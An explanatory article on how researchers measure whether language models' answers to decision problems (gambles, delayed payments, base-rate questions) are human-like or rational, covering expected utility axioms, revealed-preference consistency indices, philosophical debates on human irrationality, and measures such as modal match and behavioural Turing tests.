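# Human-like and rational answers in language-model decisions: how each is measured and whether they can be separated

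## Two standards for judging the same answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers now give these models the decision problems that psychologists and economists have long given to human volunteers, such as choosing between two gambles, deciding whether to wait a day for a larger payment, or estimating how probable an event is. They judge the model's decision answer, meaning the option, estimate or amount it gives, by two standards. An answer is human-like if it resembles people's answers, on whatever measure of resemblance a study adopts. It is rational if it satisfies a normative standard, which is a rule for how one ought to choose or judge. People often break such rules, so the most human-like answer is often not rational. It is less obvious whether a model's answers can become more rational without becoming less human-like.

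Two problems from *Prospect Theory* (1979), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, illustrate the conflict. Bini, Cong and colleagues gave both problems to twelve models in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). In the first problem, the participant has just received $1,000 and chooses between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. In the second, she has just received $2,000 and chooses between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Most people take the sure option in the first problem and the gamble in the second.

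Write W for what the participant owned beforehand, and the difference between the problems disappears:

| Problem | Wealth before choosing | Final wealth if she gambles | Final wealth if she takes the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given $1,000 | W + 1,000 | W + 1,000 or W + 2,000, each with probability ½ | W + 1,500 |
| Given $2,000 | W + 2,000 | W + 1,000 or W + 2,000, each with probability ½ | W + 1,500 |

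Under the usual normative standard for such choices, a rational chooser picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines an act's expected utility as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome given the act. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where U(o) is a number for how much the chooser prefers outcome o.

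Someone who prefers the sure option in the first problem must have a utility function in which U(W + 1,500) is greater than ½U(W + 1,000) + ½U(W + 2,000). Preferring the gamble in the second problem requires the reverse inequality, so no single utility function can fit both choices. This argument assumes that final wealth matters, not the gain or loss along the way. It also doesn't cover someone who is exactly indifferent between the options, such as a person who cares only about average dollars, since both options average W + 1,500.

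Under expected utility theory, taking the gamble both times is just as consistent as taking the sure option both times, although Bini and colleagues count only the latter as rational. The theory's recommendation depends on how much the chooser values each outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella example shows. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to carry is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, which keeps their order, leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

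Researchers keep preference questions apart from belief questions. A preference question asks what to choose, given stated outcomes, probabilities or dates, such as whether to accept an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, or whether to take $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The answer depends partly on the respondent's tastes. A belief question asks what is true or probable, and usually has an answer one can calculate. One that Bini and colleagues use describes a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15, and asks which recorded more days on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because the share of boys tends to stray further from one half in small samples. Chance alone produces about 55 such days a year there and about 25 in the large hospital.

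The standard for beliefs that change with evidence is Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Another belief question describes Jack, a careful man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, drawn at random from a group of either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. If the description is twice as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer, the probability that Jack is an engineer is 0.82 in the first group and 0.46 in the second. A respondent who gives about the same figure for both has neglected the base rate, which is the proportion of engineers in the group.

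Base-rate neglect is an example of a cognitive bias, which *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) defines as a systematic deviation from rational judgment. A systematic deviation has a direction and sometimes a size, unlike errors that scatter in all directions, which are only noise. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) uses a model by the economist David Grether that raises the prior odds to the power α and the strength of the evidence to the power β. Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and an α below 1 gives base-rate neglect. At α = 0, the respondent ignores the groups and gives Jack a probability of two thirds both times.

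Whether a model's bias is a fault depends on how the model is used. A researcher who simulates consumers or voters wants the model to reproduce human biases, while someone who asks it how to invest usually wants an answer without them. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found evidence that these two uses conflict. They compared 120 models trained to produce replies people approve of with the same models before that training, to see which version better predicted real human decisions. In bargaining, persuasion and other games of several rounds, the earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The approval-trained version predicted better in one-shot games, by about 4 to 1, and in simple lotteries, by about 2 to 1. The two uses therefore seem to conflict most where people depart furthest from the normative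 standard, and may hardly conflict elsewhere.

### How researchers test a model as a participant

Bini and colleagues give a model the original questions in place of a human volunteer. Their fixed prompt contains an instruction to treat the two wealth problems as completely separate, then a template for the reply, then the problems. The template has places for a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, a short explanation, and a letter that classes the reasoning as intuitive or analytical. The researchers put both problems in one call to the model because the inconsistency is between two choices by the same respondent. They treat each call as one participant and make 100 calls per question for each model, so the share of calls that return a given answer corresponds to the share of people who give it in the human experiment.

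Identical prompts can produce different answers because a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of T raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.9 and option A 0.1 at temperature 1. B's probability rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.5, the value Bini and colleagues chose, and falls to 0.75 at temperature 2.

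*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found some variation between runs at temperature zero in models that companies serve over the internet, even though a model at that setting should always return its most likely token and Bini and colleagues describe the output as deterministic. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, could not set it for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as survey respondents, had to run Claude Opus 4.7 at its provider's default.

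Calling a model 100 times is a poor substitute for asking 100 people, because the model's answers vary less. On the wealth problems, each of Bini and colleagues' four large benchmark models gave the same pair of choices in all 100 calls. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the sure option and then the gamble, while Llama 3 70B chose the sure option twice. More recent models also vary less than people do. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, found that repeated runs at temperature 1 recovered 72% of the variability among people for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

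Raising the temperature sometimes makes the spread of a model's answers more like the human spread. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that it did so for Qwen-32B by widening the spread. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, had Llama 3.3 70B rate people's abilities from short sentences and saw almost no change between temperatures of 0 and 2. Both findings can hold because a higher temperature spreads out answers when the model already divides its probability among them, but has almost no effect when one answer holds nearly all of it. Brousse and Radpour add that even a wide spread would be noise around a single judgment, whereas people differ because they read the question differently. A tiny p-value from 100 calls is therefore evidence of little more than one model's consistency on one wording.

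Bini and colleagues label the sure option B in both wealth problems, so a model biased toward the letter B would give the same answers as a consistently risk-averse one. To avoid this problem in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) start a new conversation for every run and randomise which letter the safe option gets. With these precautions and 30 runs per condition, loss wording still lowered the share of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points in all six models when they were given no further information about the options.

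### Three senses of "separable"

Answer shares like these can bear on three different claims. The two properties are separable *by definition* if the labels allow every combination of them. A crossed scheme, which scores correctness and human-likeness separately, allows all four. An exclusive scheme does not, because an answer that counts as rational cannot also count as human-like. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a mix of questions, including some that most people get right, and two researchers label the same answers:

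| Label (invented shares) | Crossed scheme | Exclusive scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Rational and human-like | 40% | not available |
| Rational only | 30% | 70% |
| Human-like only | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

The researcher who uses the crossed scheme reports that 60% of the answers are human-like, and her colleague reports 20%, though they would agree that 70% are rational.

The properties are separable *in the data* if they vary independently across models or questions. Here are four imaginary models under a crossed scheme:

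| Model (invented shares) | Rational | Human-like |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 60% |
| D | 40% | 30% |

Knowing how rational one of these models is does not help predict how human-like it is, but the two properties are not fully independent in real models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) scored 20 models on risky choices by correlating their choice rates with those of 360 people and with those of a chooser who always maximises the average payoff. Leading models built for step-by-step reasoning correlated with the maximiser at 0.86 or more, and leading conversational models at less than 0.5. No leading model of either kind correlated with people at more than 0.42. Larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones on both measures, so the properties are not simple opposites. However, the reasoning models were usually a little less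 human-like than the conversational ones.

Finally, the properties are separable *under intervention* if something moves one and leaves the other unchanged. The intervention might be a role prompt, an instruction that tells the model what kind of decision-maker to be:

| Condition (invented shares, exclusive scheme) | Rational | Human-like | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role prompt | 40% | 30% | 30% |
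| Role prompt | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The rational share has risen by 15 points, entirely from answers previously classed as neither, while the human-like share has stayed the same. An intervention can therefore change one property's share without changing the other's, even under an exclusive scheme, where no answer can be classed as both. The reverse can also happen. A crossed scheme defines the two properties separately and allows four combinations, but every actual answer may fall into only two of them.

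Differences between models are also a poor guide to what a prompt will do. Models A and B might differ because their developers trained them differently, and there may be no prompt that makes one answer like the other. Ge and colleagues trace the gap between their two groups mainly to training for mathematical reasoning, which changes the model itself. A successful prompt, in turn, doesn't show how human-likeness and rationality vary across models. It could raise the rational share in every model tested without making answers more or less human-like, and the models that started with the highest rational shares could still be the least human-like.

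Showing separability under intervention also requires evidence that something did not change, which is harder to get than evidence of a change. If each row of the last table came from 100 calls, the 95% margin of error on the change in the human-like share would be about ±13 points. Chandramouli and Gernand sensibly call a difference within threshold only if its whole 95% interval lies within 10 points of zero, and inconclusive if the interval includes zero but extends beyond that range. By that rule, the zero difference between the two 30% figures would be inconclusive, and it would take a little over 160 calls per condition to bring it within threshold.

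## What makes an answer rational

Researchers test whether an answer is rational in three ways, and an answer can pass one test and fail another. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its experiments with a choice between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. If a researcher asks a model what the gamble pays on average, the correct answer can be calculated, and it is $10. If she instead gives the model the goal of winning as much as possible on average, a model that takes the $5 fails to meet that goal.

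If no goal is stated, taking a sure $5 over a 10% chance of $100 is not a mistake in itself. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the money won gets about 2.2 from the sure $5 and an expected 0.1 × √100 = 1 from the gamble. The researcher can only check whether the choice is consistent with the chooser's other choices. It would be inconsistent if the same chooser also gave up a sure $5 for a 5% chance of $100. As Buchanan and Foster argue in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), no choice between competing ends is correct in the abstract, because the trade-off depends on preference.

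Correctness is therefore the right standard for belief questions, and consistency for preference questions. A study can blur the two by scoring a preference question as though the model had been given a goal. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tend to maximise average winnings even when not asked to. This behaviour is perfect if the standard is average payoff, but it is only one of many consistent patterns under expected utility theory.

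### The axioms of expected utility

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that a chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
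- **Continuity:** if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if the chooser prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability p and otherwise C.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money without limit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap C for B, B for A and then A for C, ending up with the option she started with and less money. Completeness has weaker support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers hold that the requirements of rationality apply only to the judgments a person actually has. Most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking the other requirements.

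People often violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence those tickets should not affect either choice. Without them, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. In terms of expected utility, choosing A over B requires 0.11U($1m) > 0.10U($5m) + 0.01U(0), and choosing D over C requires the reverse inequality.

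Some philosophers think the problem lies with the axiom rather than with the people who violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion of this kind among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. A person may reasonably care that A is the only option that rules out leaving with nothing.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on a related set of axioms. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single token, so none could reason first. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. All twelve scored 1.000 for preferring a portfolio that was better on both return and risk.

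They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different requirement from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom despite the similar name. It requires that adding a clearly inferior third portfolio not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two and seldom changed which one it favoured, so it would matter mainly when the model was close to indifferent.

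All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model's preferences with the formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, V is 4.6 for Qwen and 3.6 for Ministral. For a riskier portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, V is 8.8 for Qwen and 0.1 for Ministral. Qwen would therefore choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, and the axioms give no reason to call either model irrational.

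### Revealed preference and the efficiency index

The axioms cover preferences between all possible gambles, and an experiment can collect only some of them. Economists therefore have tests that work on a short list of purchases. Here an agent spends a budget of 10 on two goods, on two occasions:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
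| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

At prices (1, 2), the agent spent its budget of 10 on (2, 4). It could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on more of either good, so if more is always better, it must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2). At prices (2, 1), it bought (4, 2) when (2, 4) would have cost 8. By the same reasoning, it must also strictly prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4), so no utility function in which more is always better fits both purchases.

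The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such reversals, including those that run through a chain of bundles. If the agent's purchases reveal that x is at least as good as y, it must never buy y when x costs strictly less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model that passes GARP cannot fail any other test of utility maximisation on the same data.

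The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how badly purchases violate GARP. It multiplies every budget by a factor e when working out what else the agent could have afforded, and takes the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, a factor of 0.9 leaves a budget of 9. The rejected bundle costs only 8, so the contradiction remains. A factor of 0.8 leaves exactly 8, the cost of the rejected bundle. The agent could then be indifferent between the bundles, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

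Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the agent. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the second. He also buys (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sells it for 10 at the first. He makes a profit of 4 on sales of 20. Andrews prefers the CCEI for training models because it changes smoothly as the purchases change. However, the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

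An agent can get a perfect score of 1 without much thought by always spending half its budget on each good, because these purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. It would score 1 even if it had no use for one of the goods.

Beliefs have a similar test. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, someone can sell it a bet on rain for 0.6 and a bet on no rain for 0.5. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, so the model spends 1.1 and always collects 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities avoids every such sure loss if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong, as when a forecaster gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9 every day and no rain 0.1.

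### What the consistency tests found

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were early to apply the efficiency index to a language model. They told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods, 25 times at different prices. In separate versions, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

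| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice from 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the original version, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP perfectly in 81 to 95 of the 100 runs, depending on the goods. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random failed it. Chen and colleagues' estimates of GPT-3.5's utility function imply that it shifted spending towards whichever good was cheaper, rather than just halving its budget.

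GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format, but the bottom two rows seriously qualify that result. Human participants' scores also fell when the prices were reworded and when the choices were given as a list of options, but GPT-3.5's fell by more. The reworded prices described the same budgets, giving the points needed for one unit instead of the units that one point would buy.

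Newer, larger models show less of this weakness. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 on both, and choosing from a list of options did not significantly change their scores. On the risk task, choosing from a list lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen2.5 7B from 0.980 to 0.902. Putting all 25 decisions in one prompt lowered the small models' scores even more, with Qwen2.5 7B falling to 0.739.

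Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. None of these personas significantly changed the efficiency scores. But in a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. A role prompt can therefore change what a model chooses without making its choices less consistent, although the evidence comes from two different sets of tasks. This may not hold for every persona, since Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

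Comparing these scores with human scores from other experiments is risky, because people who make more choices have more chances to be inconsistent. In a dataset used by *GARP-EFM* (2026), only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP over 50 purchases, and the average index was 0.870. Andrews adds that the tests on GPT-3.5 used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a harder test could expose more inconsistency.

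### The standard is a choice

Consistency tests accept any utility function. Many studies are stricter, and what they add affects which answers they call rational. Bini and colleagues attribute their rational answer to the two wealth problems, the sure option both times, to the expected utility framework, but it follows only if the chooser is also risk-averse. Here are three choosers who start with nothing, so that each problem offers $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000:

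| Utility of x dollars | Sure option | Gamble | Consistent choices | Bini and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 38.7 | 38.2 | sure both times | rational |
| x | 1,500 | 1,500 | any pair | depends on the pair |
| x² | 2.25 million | 2.5 million | gamble both times | other |

"Rational" here means both consistent and cautious. The choosers in the first and last rows both maximise expected utility, but the one in the last row gets the same label as someone who gambles in the first problem and takes the sure loss in the second.

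Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms neither require caution nor rule it out. The case for requiring it is that an extra dollar is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and finance textbooks generally assume risk-averse investors, but that is a claim about what people should want. The extra requirement didn't affect the baseline results of the four large benchmark models, because none of them gave an "other" answer to this question. It could matter a great deal when a prompt changes the answers. If a model went from gambling twice to taking the sure option twice, its rational share would rise and its "other" share would fall, even though its choices were consistent both before and after.

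Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, is an error. The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather draw from the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. If they were maximising expected utility, they would have to think that red and black each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn, so the two probabilities would sum to less than 1.

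One response is that a person who doesn't know the odds needn't settle on a single probability. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms for a chooser who considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst case. If she thinks the share of red balls could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, she values a $100 bet on either colour the same as a 30% chance of winning $100. Preferring the known urn both times is then rational. Andrews says full expected utility rules out departures that may be reasonable or desirable, including this one. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) object that allowing this preference also allows behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information.

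Whether ambiguity aversion is irrational remains disputed, so researchers who label it irrational are adopting one side's standard. Tak and colleagues found strong ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B, a small model that otherwise came close to maximising average winnings. This aversion is human-like, but it is irrational by the usual standard and rational by Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

Broad benchmarks combine even more standards. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields, from psychology to game theory. Some of its tests, such as logic puzzles and questions about base rates, have correct answers. Others are questionnaires on which a model reports, for example, how much it enjoys thinking. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two players each do better by betraying the other, the benchmark counts betrayal as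 rational. In an endlessly repeated version, it rewards cooperation by scoring a group of models on how close their total payoff comes to the maximum.

Each of these scores has some justification, since repetition gives players a reason to cooperate that a single round does not. But Zhou and colleagues' main finding, that larger models are more rational, is hard to interpret without knowing which tests produced it. A model's score could rise because it got better at logic or because it described itself as more thoughtful.

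### Whether human and rational answers can come fully apart

If researchers have to choose a standard, they need some basis for the choice. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that human judgment supplies it, at least in part, and that people therefore cannot be as irrational as the experiments suggest. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the most direct version in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981):

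1. A rule of reasoning has authority only because it systematises the intuitions that people have about particular cases.
2. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason must fit those same intuitions.
3. So the rules that people are able to follow are the ones they ought to follow.
4. When people in an experiment give a "wrong" answer, they have therefore slipped, lacked some education, or met an experimenter who applied the wrong rule.

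Cohen compares reasoning to grammar. English speakers often make mistakes, but it makes little sense to say they are all wrong about what counts as English.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already attacked the first premise in 1980. They argued that some people, even on reflection, accept the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely. If considered intuitions were enough to justify a rule, the fallacy would be justified for those people. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes similar stubbornness in a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw four half-masked cards and had to say which masks they must remove to check the rule that every card with a circle on its left half also has one on its right. Of 128 students, 5 answered correctly. Some participants then saw that a card they had not chosen disproved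 the rule, but still insisted that they hadn't needed to look at it.

Some evidence also supports Cohen. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, notes that people are much better at recognising a rational conclusion than at producing one, which would be odd if normative rules had no place in human thinking. But this supports Cohen only on judgments people make after reflection. Studies of language models usually define a human-like answer by participants' first answers, which Cohen accepts can be wrong.

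Stich attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the argument that we can describe someone as having beliefs only if we treat her as rational, so someone who always reasoned irrationally would have no beliefs. Stich replies that we easily describe people whose beliefs are inconsistent, including Wason's participants. He thinks we need only assume that other people are like us, and we make such mistakes ourselves.

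The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a strategy is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, whether or not it obeys the laws of logic or probability. Simple strategies often succeed. Daniel Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) reported that 62% of American students and 100% of German students correctly said that San Diego was larger than San Antonio. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and guessed that the city they recognised was bigger. Gigerenzer adds that many experiments present information in a form that people rarely meet. In his 1995 work with Ulrich Hoffrage, the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16% to 46% when the problems gave counts of people instead of probabilities. He concludes that breaking a textbook rule in the laboratory is poor evidence of irrationality.

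His evidence is good reason to doubt that people reason badly in general, but it doesn't make their wrong answers right. More than half of the answers in the easier format still broke Bayes' rule, and the small hospital still records more days with over 60% boys, even if the habit that leads people to say otherwise is useful. Stich makes a related point against the claim that natural selection must have made us rational. Rats that fall ill after eating something with a new taste will avoid that taste, even if the illness came hours later and had another cause. This habit may produce more false beliefs than true ones and still help rats survive, because avoiding a safe food does little harm and eating a poisonous one can kill them.

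Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) add the cost of thinking. In their resource-rational analysis, a mind should use the strategy h, among those it is able to run, that maximises

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h].

Lieder and Griffiths argue that many human biases are rational because they are what a mind would show if it made good use of limited time and computing power. Suppose that careful thought gives the right answer 90% of the time and a quick guess 75%, but that 2 points are deducted for the extra effort of careful thought. If a right answer is worth 10 points, guessing is better, with an average score of 7.5 against 7. If a right answer is worth 100 points, careful thought is better, with an average of 88 against 75.

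The argument works only if researchers can independently measure the time and effort needed to avoid a mistake. Otherwise they can excuse any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much of either. The argument also supports a human-like answer much better when it comes from a person than when it comes from a language model. A model may be able to write thousands of words of reasoning in the time a person needs to read the question, so a shortcut that makes sense for a person may be an error for a model.

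Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2000) proposed a way to test such defences of human reasoning. They argued that researchers had paid too much attention to the most common answer and too little to differences between people. If most people are right and the textbook rule is wrong, the most able people should be no more likely than others to follow the rule. If mistakes are only random slips, someone who errs on one task should be no more likely to err on another. On many classic tasks, including Wason's, they found that people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability gave the textbook answer more often, and that people who did well on one task tended to do well on others.

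On some problems about base rates, however, abler people were no more likely to give the textbook answer. Stanovich and West took this as a sign that experimenters may have chosen the wrong rule or that participants had understood the question differently. They also concluded that limited computing capacity explains some of the errors, as Lieder and Griffiths would expect. Stanovich and West still rely on human judgment to decide which rules are right, as Cohen could reply, but they use the judgment of the ablest people, whose answers to many of these questions are not the most common ones.

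## What makes an answer human-like

People rarely all agree on the answer to a decision problem, so a model's answers can resemble theirs in several ways. The least demanding test is whether the model agrees with most people, and the most demanding is whether it can predict what a particular person will choose in an unfamiliar task. Studies that call answers "human-like" use tests from both ends of this range, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

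### Agreement with the most common answer

Modal match is the share of a model's answers that match the answer people gave most often. Bini and colleagues use this measure, but count an answer as human-like only if it is also irrational. They then test whether human-like answers make up more than half of a model's 100 answers to a question.

Suppose that 60% of people choose one option and 40% the other, and that the minority's option is the rational one. Three models answer the question 100 times each:

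| Model | Answers | Modal match | Total variation distance | Rational share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always the majority's option | 100% | 0.4 | 0% |
| B | the majority's option 60 times | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| C | always the minority's option | 0% | 0.6 | 100% |

Model B reproduces the distribution of human answers exactly but scores 60% on modal match. Model A scores 100%, although it never gives the answer that 40% of people gave. Real people would score 60%, so a model that scores higher on this problem gives less varied answers than people do.

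Total variation distance avoids this problem by comparing the shares for every option:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ is the share of the model's answers that do. For model A, this is ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when people and the model never choose the same option.

When a problem has only two options, a model's rational share determines its score on both measures of human-likeness. In the example, modal match is 100% minus the model's rational share, and distance is the gap between that share and people's, which is 40%. If a prompt raises the model's rational share from 20% to 40%, the model becomes less human-like by modal match, which falls from 80% to 60%, but perfectly human-like by distance, which falls from 0.2 to 0.

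Modal match always changes when the rational share does. The distance stays the same only by coincidence, as when the rational share rises from 30% to 50%. To change one property alone, a researcher generally needs a problem with at least three possible answers, or a set of problems that includes some that most people answer correctly.

### Behavioural Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator question a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, turned this idea into a statistical test of behaviour. They had chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six economic games, 30 times in each role, and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has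 no say. Other games involve trust, bargaining, risk and contributions to a common fund.

For each role, Mei and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the chatbot's actions and one person's action, and asked which of the two was more common among people. The more common action won. They also ran the test with a second person in place of the chatbot. These are the averages across roles:

| Player compared with a random person | Won | Tied | Lost |
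|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |
| Another person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |

GPT-4 did better than a real person, which is possible because the test rewards typical answers. As Mei and colleagues point out, a chatbot that always gives the most common human answer can never lose. In the 60/40 example, model A would win 40% of the time and tie otherwise. Model B, which matches people exactly, would win 24% of the time and lose 24%. An interrogator who already knew how the models behaved would judge differently, because the majority's answer is more likely to come from A than from a person.

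GPT-4 did worst in the prisoner's dilemma, where it won 3.8% of comparisons and lost 50.3%. It cooperated in 92% of its first rounds, compared with 45% for people. Its answers also varied much less than people's. As dictator, it offered an equal split every time. A significant share of people kept all the money, but neither chatbot ever did.

Mei and colleagues argue that a difference in spread is not informative in itself, because the human answers come from many people and the chatbot's come from one respondent. This is a good argument if the chatbot represents one person, but not if a researcher treats 100 calls to a model as 100 participants, as Bini and colleagues do.

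*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on leading models from five companies and added the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount one would have to shift a model's answers to make their distribution match the human one. It suits questions about amounts, where some answers are closer to the human ones than others. If every person gives away $50 and a model always gives $49, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only $1.

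The two tests gave very different results. Llama 3.1 405B did best in the Turing test, with 46.4% wins and 24.1% losses, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 29.9% wins and 52.9% losses. Yet they were almost equally far from the human distribution, at 22.28 and 22.24. Llama was only 4.45 from Mistral Large 2, so these two models resembled each other far more than either resembled people. An old version of GPT-3.5 was closest to people, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to its more varied choices.

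Even a model that matches the spread of human answers on each problem can combine its answers across problems in ways that people don't. Suppose people split 60/40 on two problems, and everyone who sides with the majority on one also does so on the other. Then 60% of people choose the majority's option twice and 40% never do. If model B chooses that option 60% of the time on each problem, independently, it matches the human shares on both. But it chooses the majority's option twice only 36% of the time, and exactly once 48% of the time, which no person does.

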